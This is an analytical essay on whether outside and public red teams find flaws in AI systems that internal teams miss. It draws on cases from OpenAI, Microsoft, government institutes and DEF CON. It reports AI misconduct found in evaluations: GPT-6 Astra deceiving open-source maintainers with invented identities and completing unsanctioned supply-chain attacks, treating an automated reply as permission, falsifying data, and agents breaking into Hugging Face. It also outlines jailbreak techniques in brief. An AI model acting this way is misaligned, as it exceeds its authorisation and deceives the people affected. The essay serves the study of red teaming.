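# Do external and public red teams find flaws in AI systems that internal teams miss?

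## Who red-teams an AI system, and what it would mean for insiders to miss a flaw

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" playing the United States, and the practice later spread to computer security (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). In AI, the target is usually a language model or a product built on one, such as a chatbot. Testers try to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, or they look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

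AI developers run their own red teams and also invite outsiders to test their systems. Legislators have begun to require outside scrutiny. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other measures, an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. An audit is broader than a red team, but part of the reasoning behind both is that outsiders notice things that insiders miss. That may well be true, but it is hard to check, because outsiders differ from insiders in much more than their employer, and because any two teams, even from the same office, will report different flaws.

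### From a threat to a written finding

A red-teaming campaign starts with a threat model, a statement of who might do what harm to whom. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what OpenAI does next. Staff pick testers whose knowledge fits the threat, decide which version of the model they get, and give them an interface and instructions. The instructions can leave testers free to explore or name the exact domains to attack. Most testers try a prompt, read the answer and try again, though some write programs that send prompts in bulk. They record each result in a fixed format, with the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the kind of harm, a risk rating, and an explanation of the rating. The developer then has to decide whether the example breaks an existing policy. Sometimes no policy covers it,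 and the team has to write one or change what it wants the model to do. Some examples then become seeds for automated tests that are run again on later models.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that can speak, red teamers noticed that it would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI built mitigations and an automated check for departures from the preset voice. A *flaw* is an underlying weakness, in this case that the model can slip into the user's voice. A *finding* is one tester's report that claims to show a flaw, so if twenty testers each reported hearing their own voice, they would have filed twenty findings about one flaw. *Severity* is how much harm a flaw makes possible beyond what people could do without it. An imitated voice could help a fraudster, but it counts towards severity only to the extent that he couldn't get one as easily from other software.

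### The kinds of team

Internal red teams are the developer's employees and any automated attackers they run. After Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022, more than 20 of its own specialists in law, security, policy and engineering tested the raw model. More than 50 specialists later attacked Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds. *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the Bing Chat testing found new risks even though it started from a list made during the GPT-4 testing. It also describes an automated attacker, a language model that Google DeepMind used to write about 500,000 opening questions for attacks on another model, Gopher.

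Contracted red teams are outside experts or firms that the developer chooses, briefs and usually pays. OpenAI recruited 41 experts for GPT-4, in fields from nuclear risk to education. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months of 2023, and taught them how to jailbreak its models, because people who know biology don't necessarily know how to get round a refusal.

Government testers are state bodies that test by agreement with the developer, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, these two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Public red teams are large open groups that gather through an event, a competition or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid flaw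 they report.

These labels describe little more than who employs the testers, and some testers employed by outside organisations have access somewhere between an outsider's and an insider's. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the arrangements, which places six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months to look at training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale,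 as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat.

### What comes bundled with the employer

Insiders usually start with better access. Ahmad and colleagues describe the range of versions a red team might test: an early snapshot of the model with no safeguards, a version with some, a nearly finished system, and the released product with its monitoring and enforcement. A team with the raw model can find dangerous knowledge that no customer could reach. A team with the released product may never see that knowledge, because a filter blocks it from the output. The difference between the two teams' findings would therefore come mostly from their access rather than from who is on each team.

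Some attacks also need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a lot of computing power. OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to test how dangerous it might become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations beyond the major labs have the infrastructure for this, so outsiders reviewed the method instead. It would make no sense to fault outsiders for missing a flaw in tests they could not run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes the broader point that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that many rigorous audits need more than access to inputs and outputs.

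Time and familiarity with the system also affect what a red team finds. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, crowd members spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. With so little time, the crowds tended to look for harms that were easy to produce rather than complicated ones. Employees also know how their colleagues built the system, which outsiders have to learn by asking. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots," meaning those of the outsiders. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last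 of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps.

Outsiders know things the developer doesn't. Ahmad and colleagues give regional politics, law and medicine as examples. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, discusses the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those users might name, are not properly blinded, and have members who are too alike. Teams can also disagree about what the job is. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at contracted firms described themselves as stand-ins for hackers who look for security bugs, while other red teamers talked about catching harmful content, much as a moderator does. But outsiders may not think differently from insiders. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff, and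 that the two groups often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter.

Insiders also have a stake in the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Feffer and colleagues think an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, and that external teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. None of the six exercises they examined stopped a model's release. But outsiders can have a stake too. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group.

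Freedom to publish is a different kind of confounder because it affects which findings become public, not what testers find. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require testers to submit their work for review and get written approval before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a term of Apollo's agreement that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Internal teams often publish even less. A flaw that employees find and fix may leave no public trace, whereas one that a bounty hunter posts can make the news. Anyone who counts flaws from the public record will therefore tend to overrate outsiders, by an unknown amount.

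### Three readings of "the insiders missed it"

When an outside tester reports a flaw that the developer had not mentioned, people will say that the insiders missed it, but they may mean different things by this.

Saying that insiders missed a flaw may mean only that they did not find it. Checking this requires the internal team's complete records up to the day of the outside report, because the team may have logged the flaw and decided to accept it. A developer's silence about a flaw doesn't show that its team missed it, since specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined.

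They may mean that the insiders *were unlikely to find it with the same resources*. No record of what one team did can show that. It takes a second internal team with the same hours, access and headcount, whose members haven't heard about the flaw, and preferably several such teams, because one miss is weak evidence about a probability. Microsoft's two rounds show the trap. The second round turned up risks that were missing from the first round's list, and both consisted of Microsoft's own specialists, so nobody would take the result to show that Microsoft employees can't find flaws. (The target had also changed, from the raw model to a product with safeguards, so it isn't a clean comparison either.)

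Saying that insiders missed a flaw may also mean that they *could not have found it*. Repeated failure doesn't prove this. If each internal team has a one-in-ten chance of finding the flaw, ten teams in a row will all miss it 35% of the time. Better evidence would be that the insiders fail, then succeed once someone gives them the language, expertise or data they lacked. One possible barrier is a lack of information about how an AI tool is used at work. Kalkar and colleagues observe that this information sits with the organisations that deploy the tool, and that often nobody collects it at all. A developer's red team can't test for conditions it doesn't know about. Even here, "could not" applies only to the company's current staff and contracts, because the company could hire the missing expert, who would then be an insider.

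### Two identical teams

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and two identical teams test it independently, each with a 0.3 chance of finding any given flaw. Each team finds about 30 flaws. The chance that both find a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they share about 9. The second team therefore finds about 21 flaws that the first team missed, 70% of its list, without any special insight. If the first team were internal and the second external, an observer could mistake this for evidence that outsiders see flaws insiders can't.

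*Coverage* is the share of existing flaws that testing has found, here 30% for one team and 51% for the two together. (People also use the word for the share of in-scope kinds of harm and use that testing has reached, which is easier to count.) *Overlap* is the share of one team's flaws that another team also found, here 9 out of 30. If the teams are identical and the flaws equally hard to find, overlap equals one team's coverage, so a small overlap can mean that both teams have found few of the flaws rather than that they think differently. In a real system nobody knows the total number of flaws, though statisticians can estimate it from overlaps.

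*Consistency* is how far separate teams that test the same system reach the same findings and verdicts. It is poor in this example, with 9 flaws in common out of 51, though neither team has made a mistake. *Reproducibility* is how often a single finding recurs when someone repeats the same test. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so if a prompt exposes a flaw one time in five, a team that tries it once has an 80% chance of missing the flaw.

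The right comparison for an external team, then, is a second internal team of equal size. Some expected numbers, each for a second team that follows an internal team which has found 30 flaws:

| Second team | Flaws it finds | Shared with the first team | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal, all flaws equally hard | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Same, with twice the effort | 51 | 15 | 36 |
| Internal, half the flaws easy and half hard | 30 | 13 | 17 |
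| External, with the opposite strengths | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Doubling the external team's effort amounts to two independent passes, which raises its chance of finding a given flaw from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The extra effort alone increases the number of new flaws found from 21 to 36, so an external team with more people or hours will look insightful even if it isn't.

In the last two rows, insiders find the easy half of the flaws with probability 0.5 and the hard half with probability 0.1. A second internal team now adds only 17 flaws, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones. The external team has the opposite strengths, finding the hard flaws with probability 0.5 and the easy ones with probability 0.1, and it adds 25. This is about as favourable a case for outsiders as one could ask for, yet being different gains the external team only 8 more flaws than a second internal team would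 add. Chance moves that difference by about 5 in either direction, so a single trial could easily show an advantage of 3 or 13.

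## Contracted experts and government institutes testing before release

None of the developers in this section ran a second internal team for comparison. They have published flaws that outsiders reported, usually with a sentence or two on what happened next. The likelihood that insiders already knew about a flaw varies a good deal from case to case.

### The flaws OpenAI credits to outside experts

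OpenAI has invited outside red teamers to test its major models since DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know how the company developed the model. For GPT-4, staff prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, they focused more on misleading images and bias. OpenAI then looks for testers with the right profession, and may also vary their age, gender, education, location and languages. The experts can add to the list of what to test, but when a chemist finds a chemistry-related problem, internal staff deserve some of the credit because they decided to recruit a chemist.

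Results from testing an early version of a model may be obsolete by launch, but testers can't test the released product until the public is using it too.

Besides the imitated voices in GPT-4o, Ahmad and colleagues describe findings from three other systems. The flaw that OpenAI's own staff are most likely to have missed was in the DALL-E series. Red teamers got round the defences against sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. The testers probably told the company something new, since the people who built the defences presumably thought they worked. But engineers often know about holes in a defence that they haven't finished, so OpenAI may have known about this one.

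Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps around misinformation, self-harm imagery and, again, sexual content. OpenAI already knew about at least sexual content as a kind of harm, so there the testers had found new ways to elicit a known harm. That may have raised the share of flaws found, but it did little to raise the share of harm categories that testing had reached.

Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. This is more a capability than a flaw, although an attacker might use it to disguise a request. OpenAI followed up by testing whether one model could compress or encrypt a passage so that another model could recover it.

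Ahmad and colleagues don't list what OpenAI's own staff had found by the same date, so they don't show that the internal team had missed any of the things the outsiders found, let alone that it was unlikely to find them. It's plausible, though, that the internal team had found none of them by then.

The comparison gets harder over time, because OpenAI turns outside findings into internal tests. When someone asks for a picture, a language model first writes the request that goes to DALL-E 3. OpenAI took the red teamers' prompts in a few areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the language model refused each prompt or rewrote it enough to satisfy the policy. If the same test catches a problem in the next model, the problem will look like an internal finding, although an outsider supplied the idea.

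### What Microsoft's own team finds, and where it asks for help

An internal team with enough products to test can find a very wide range of flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which started in 2018 and had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team only looks for risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. It is part of Microsoft but something of an outsider to the people who built a given product.

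The five operations the paper describes in detail have little in common. In one, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the team put the instructions in an image. In another, the team connected a jailbroken language model to speech software to build a working prototype of an automated phone scammer. In a third, it posed as a user in distress in long conversations with a chatbot. To look for gender bias in an image generator, it sent prompts that left people's gender unspecified, 50 times each, and labelled the results by hand. It also found an ordinary software bug unrelated to the model. A video application used an outdated component through which an attacker might reach Microsoft's internal resources.

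These cases are some evidence against the worry that in-house teams keep to the company's own categories of harm, since bias and the treatment of distressed users are well outside traditional security work. (Microsoft chose which five of the 80 to describe, of course.)

Most of the help the team asks for is with judging outputs rather than eliciting them. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that language models can score simple things such as hate speech but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team needed subject experts to assess content that it couldn't assess itself. It is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to draw up guidelines on distressed users. It also wants people from more cultures. When it tested a small model, Phi-3.5, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the refusals that the model had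 learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team doubts that this result is conclusive for languages with less training data, or for places where people understand harm differently.

Each of these needs is for knowledge, which experts inside the company could also provide. Some of the people working on the distress guidelines are colleagues from Microsoft Research. At least on this account, a company that hired enough doctors and linguists would have less need for contracted ones.

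Bullwinkel and colleagues mention one flaw in a Microsoft product that a separate group of researchers found. Weiss and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The weakness was in how the replies travelled over the network, so a team that tested only the model would have missed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite it as a reason for red teams to attack whole systems.

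### Government testers and a product already in use

The 2025 work of the two government institutes includes a stronger case, because the flaws had reached customers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two security vulnerabilities that OpenAI calls novel. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

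CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The insiders very probably had not found the full attack, since a company that can fix something so serious in a day is unlikely to have knowingly left it in a live product. They may still have seen one of the two vulnerabilities and dismissed it as harmless, as CAISI nearly did, which would mean they found the bug but missed its severity. Someone who tried the working attack only once also had an even chance of seeing it fail.

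It is much less clear whether OpenAI's team was *unlikely* to find the attack. OpenAI attributes the discovery to CAISI's mix of skills in conventional software security and in hijacking AI agents. That mix may be uncommon, but an AI company can hire for it. CAISI also had help in its search from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI could have used too.

The UK institute worked with OpenAI more like a temporary part of its internal team. From May 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as OpenAI strengthened them, and the two met roughly every week. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some on universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system and others on errors in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering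 moderation. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs.

Some of these flaws probably shouldn't count as ones OpenAI's internal teams missed, because AISI was partly testing prototypes. OpenAI was still building the safeguards and may well have found some of the same flaws a month later.

AISI also had access that no attacker would have. OpenAI gave it model variants without some of their guardrails, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the safety monitors. It also turned off individual defences so that AISI could test the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to find without this access. By the end, AISI could still find universal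 attacks, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. The extra access makes the testing more efficient, but it also makes the findings less severe.

OpenAI reports over 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards. Concluding that AISI found a dozen things those campaigns missed would require a list of what the campaigns found and the number of hours AISI spent testing.

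Anthropic worked with both institutes in the same period. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at both companies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI singles out the value of the in-depth access that both companies gave it, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Internal teams have this kind of access by default.

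### Rivals as outsiders

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of an exercise from earlier that summer, in which each ran its internal tests on the other's models. These testers were unusual outsiders because they already knew how to test a frontier model, so anything new they found would be hard to attribute to general skill. They brought a set of tests that the model's own developer hadn't written.

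A developer can check whether it needed the rival's staff or only the rival's tests by running those tests itself. If OpenAI's staff got the same result from Anthropic's test as Anthropic had, then OpenAI had lacked the test rather than the people, and companies could get much of the benefit by swapping tests. If only Anthropic's staff could make the test work, that would be better evidence for using outside testers. Each company also writes tests around its own policies, so a refusal that one counts as a success might count as a failure at the other. Some of the "flaws" found in these exchanges will therefore be disagreements about what the model should do.

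### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra that disagree

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. Before the release, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets it hadn't been asked to attack. OpenAI tested for similar behavior, but the two tests rank Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in opposite orders.

AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra's actions affected no real systems. AISI also turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt. Astra invented identities to deceive the developers of open-source projects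 and delivered malicious code to them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

The closest internal measure in the alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a honeypot test. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model must capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. It then planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test equipment, where a model could get it only by breaking into something outside its assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

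| | OpenAI's internal test | AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned task | The hardest problems of a hacking benchmark | Difficult simulated hacking challenges, after earlier attempts have failed |
| Forbidden route | A planted service in the test equipment | Open-source projects on the simulated internet |
| What counts | A substantial attack on the planted service | A completed supply-chain attack |
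| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both tests ran without the production safeguards against hacking, so those safeguards can't explain the difference. Ability may explain part of it. Completing a supply-chain attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the better hacker, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score could be low partly because it failed to complete attacks it started. Training may also play a part. OpenAI says that it built no training exercises around the honeypot, but that its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. Astra may have learned that stealing the answer from the test equipment is cheating without learning that attacking a stranger's software project is too. This is a guess, and checking it would require a third test.

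The wording of the task made a large difference. According to AISI's earlier counts, which OpenAI reports in the system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It isn't clear why AISI's later figure is 29.2% rather than 12%. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from a revised set-up or a different way of counting. The models rank the same with either figure, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% would hold up under the earlier set-up.

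Astra was more dangerous than the two older models by one standard, but it also often asked for permission before attacking, which Help Net Security reports the older models never did. Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The biggest doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra would behave the same way outside a simulation. Astra often considered that its environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the 29.2% figure is a much weaker guide to its behavior in real ones. But AISI points out that models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went ahead. OpenAI's honeypot result has a similar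 weakness, because Astra often reasoned in that test about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

Other outside testers mostly agreed with OpenAI about Astra. Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks, tried to take over the model with instructions hidden in web pages and files. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal tests of the same weakness also showed an improvement, but their failure rates were far lower because OpenAI averages over single attempts by its own automated attackers. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo put little weight on the low figure because it had only three days to test and, in at least 41% of samples, Astra's reasoning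 showed that the model suspected a test.

OpenAI had a good test, a honeypot, for a failing closely related to the supply-chain attacks. Based on that test and others, the company described Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The honeypot alone, however, would have given a misleading picture of Astra's behaviour on supply-chain attacks. OpenAI and AISI probably got different results because they had different past incidents in mind. OpenAI wrote its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, while AISI based its own on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. AISI also had some experience of runaway agents itself. In an earlier evaluation that it ran 122 times, it found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

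A second team inside OpenAI could have built AISI's test if someone had told it to start from those other accidents. Both tests also check for a kind of failure that had already happened, and AISI says spotting entirely new kinds is still an unsolved problem.

### Which findings become public

OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's awkward result in the system card for the model it concerns. Developers usually have much more control over what people learn. When Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise, they describe the findings as "select examples from red teaming that influenced decision making."

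This is sensible to publish, but it is a badly biased sample for judging whether outsiders find what insiders miss. In the earlier example of two identical teams, the second team finds 30 flaws, 9 of which the first team already knew. If the developer published five of the 30 at random, one or two would probably be flaws it already knew. But a known flaw rarely influences a decision, because the developer has already made that decision. If the developer instead publishes five flaws that changed something, all five will probably be new, and the outsiders will seem to find only what the insiders missed, even though the two teams are equally good.

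Selective publication can also make outside testers look less effective than they are. A company has more reason to publicize a flaw it fixed quickly, as OpenAI did with one in a single business day, than one nobody knows how to fix, which is embarrassing and perhaps dangerous to describe. OpenAI says in its post on the 2025 collaborations that it is sharing examples, and the ones it describes led to fixes or improvements. AISI and NIST issued short statements at the time that referred readers to the companies' posts for details. A year later, AISI published its own account of Astra, with a paper, which gave readers a second source. Independent accounts matter most when tester and developer disagree, as they did over the reported bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

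Publishing more outside findings would not show which flaws the internal team missed without the developer's own list to compare them with. A developer could freeze its list of known flaws on the day the outsiders start, and a third party could later compare the outsiders' reports with that list. OpenAI already has its red teamers record findings in a fixed format, so the comparison would take fairly little work. The main obstacle is probably that the third party would need to see flaws the developer had found and decided not to fix.

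## The public red-teaming events at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

Public red teams consist of many people whom the developer did not choose. The best-known examples took place at DEF CON, a hacking convention held every August in Las Vegas. In 2023, more than two thousand people each spent a short time attacking eight companies' models, but none of the companies seems to have said publicly that it learned of a new flaw. The 2024 event was smaller, and participants had to provide much better evidence. The developer involved said that they had found jailbreaks it hadn't accounted for.

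### Twenty-one tasks in 2023

AI Village, the group that runs DEF CON's AI events, organised the 2023 challenge with SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House supported the event, which Mislove (2023) described in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* as the first public assessment of its kind.

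Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 tasks. When they thought they had completed a task, they submitted the conversation to human judges, who accepted or rejected it. Accepted submissions earned points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every task. The tasks included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a calculation wrong, describe a city that doesn't exist, claim to be a licensed therapist, or do something harmful in another language that it wouldn't do in English.

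Nearly all the tasks named a failure that the organisers already expected. One asked participants to repeat a known prompt injection, an attack that slips new instructions into a model's input. Participants who completed a task had therefore usually found a new example of a known kind of harm. The main exception was a task that asked for a harmful response by any method not on the organisers' handout. It drew 678 conversations, but the companies could already have known about methods that the handout left out.

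Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, and the judges accepted 2,702. That is 42.3% of submissions, but the slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%. The organisers must have divided by 5,953, which leaves out 431 submissions. Perhaps the judges did not grade those, or the organisers excluded them as invalid. The slides also report an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but 17,469 divided by 2,244 is 7.8. These discrepancies are small enough to ignore unless someone wants to compare the acceptance rate with another event's.

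A large crowd doesn't guarantee good coverage if its members can all choose the same few tasks, and participants spread their effort very unevenly. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations. That task, the bad arithmetic task and one about talking a simulated administrator into granting access made up 31% of all conversations. Only 414 conversations tested for harms in other languages, and 191 looked for overcorrection, where a model handles a question about a minority group differently from the same question about the majority.

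### What was new, and to whom

Humane Intelligence published its analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the main findings. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked. Confidently stating something false also often worked, because the model tended to agree. The analysts concluded that innocent users could accidentally do the same by mentioning their beliefs or preferences. They also found that the models mostly matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote and, in a few cases, calmed the exchange. They contrasted this with social media algorithms, which they say can radicalise people further.

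Professional red teamers might miss problems that innocent users run into, because they are trying to break something. But this isn't evidence that the companies were unaware their models were too agreeable. Employees of Cohere and Google helped write the report, and the organisers had tried to borrow from the developers' internal practices.

The public data can't settle the question either. The conversations in the dataset are not labeled by vendor, and the eight systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied models with extra safety layers, while others supplied research models with little safety training. A successful attack on one of those research models would not have surprised the company that supplied it. Each developer could have compared the accepted submissions with its own records, and some may have done so privately. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge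 Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the data also went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, so informing developers was only part of the purpose.

### A stricter rule in 2024

Participants in the 2024 event tested one system, which combined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful prompts and replies. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part over two days and filed 200 reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had for bounties.

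CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) notes that the 2023 tasks rewarded one-off prompts. In 2024, participants had to show that the system departed systematically from its model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs. According to OLMo's card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer is consistent with that claim, so it didn't count as a flaw under the event's rules. A weakness that the card admitted wouldn't have counted either, though it would still be a flaw in the ordinary sense. The organisers made the card's claims too ambitious so that participants would have something to find.

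Testers need many prompts to show that a system's refusal rate differs from the stated one. Suppose a system refuses 95% of toxic questions about every group. A tester who asks 20 questions about left-handed people has a 26% chance of getting at least two answers, which is a measured refusal rate of 90% or lower. If the tester repeats this for 20 groups, about five will seem to contradict the model card by chance. With 200 questions about one group, the chance of measuring a rate of 90% or lower falls to about 0.3%.

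A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. Volunteers helped participants argue for their reports.

The panel had to change its rules during the event. Many participants came from computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove a vulnerability, and they kept submitting single prompts that had produced harmful output. On the first day, the panel started paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of systematic failure. Participants then produced so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the panel stopped the $50 payments by the end of the day.

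One security engineer was frustrated when the panel refused to accept single prompts as sufficient evidence, and again when it stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks. But he kept talking to the panel and learned to build a systematic case. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. That included two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, so the remaining $350 probably came from seven $50 bounties.

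McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports they accepted. At these prices, $7,400 could have paid for about 20 to 110 reports.

### One report from idea to verdict

The winner of the prize for the best single report described the experience on the blog of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The winner first used an ordinary jailbreak, switching between English, Japanese and Korean to get a dangerous answer out of OLMo. The judges asked for better statistics, and the improved report earned a bounty. On the second day, the organisers announced that submissions must be in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages.

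The winner was also confused by the new demand for systematic flaws and asked an organiser about it, then decided to attack the model card instead of the filter. The card advertised broad abilities but didn't address legal advice, where it seemed a wrong answer could hurt someone.

The winner first tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal myths. This worked, but someone had to read each answer closely to see whether it was wrong. The winner then asked for help with laws that did not exist. Any summary of an imaginary law must be made up, so these answers were much easier to judge. After finding eight prompts that usually worked, the winner submitted a report with the success rate of each. A judge replied that it had great potential but needed 20 different prompts. The winner wrote 12 more and won. The institute changed the model card to warn that the model might give professional advice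 by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

It's debatable whether the institute had missed this flaw. McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which participants hadn't seen, already ruled out legal advice. So the institute knew that people shouldn't rely on OLMo for this and had left that warning out of the card. The institute may still have learned something new from the report about how readily OLMo invented laws.

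McGregor and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Allen Institute, give better evidence elsewhere in the paper. They write that participants found a collection of jailbreaks that were "previously unaccounted for" in the safety programme. This is close to a direct admission by a developer, which is rare. By processing the reports, the panel also discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. Instead of blocking the reply when it detected a harmful request, WildGuard passed the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow.

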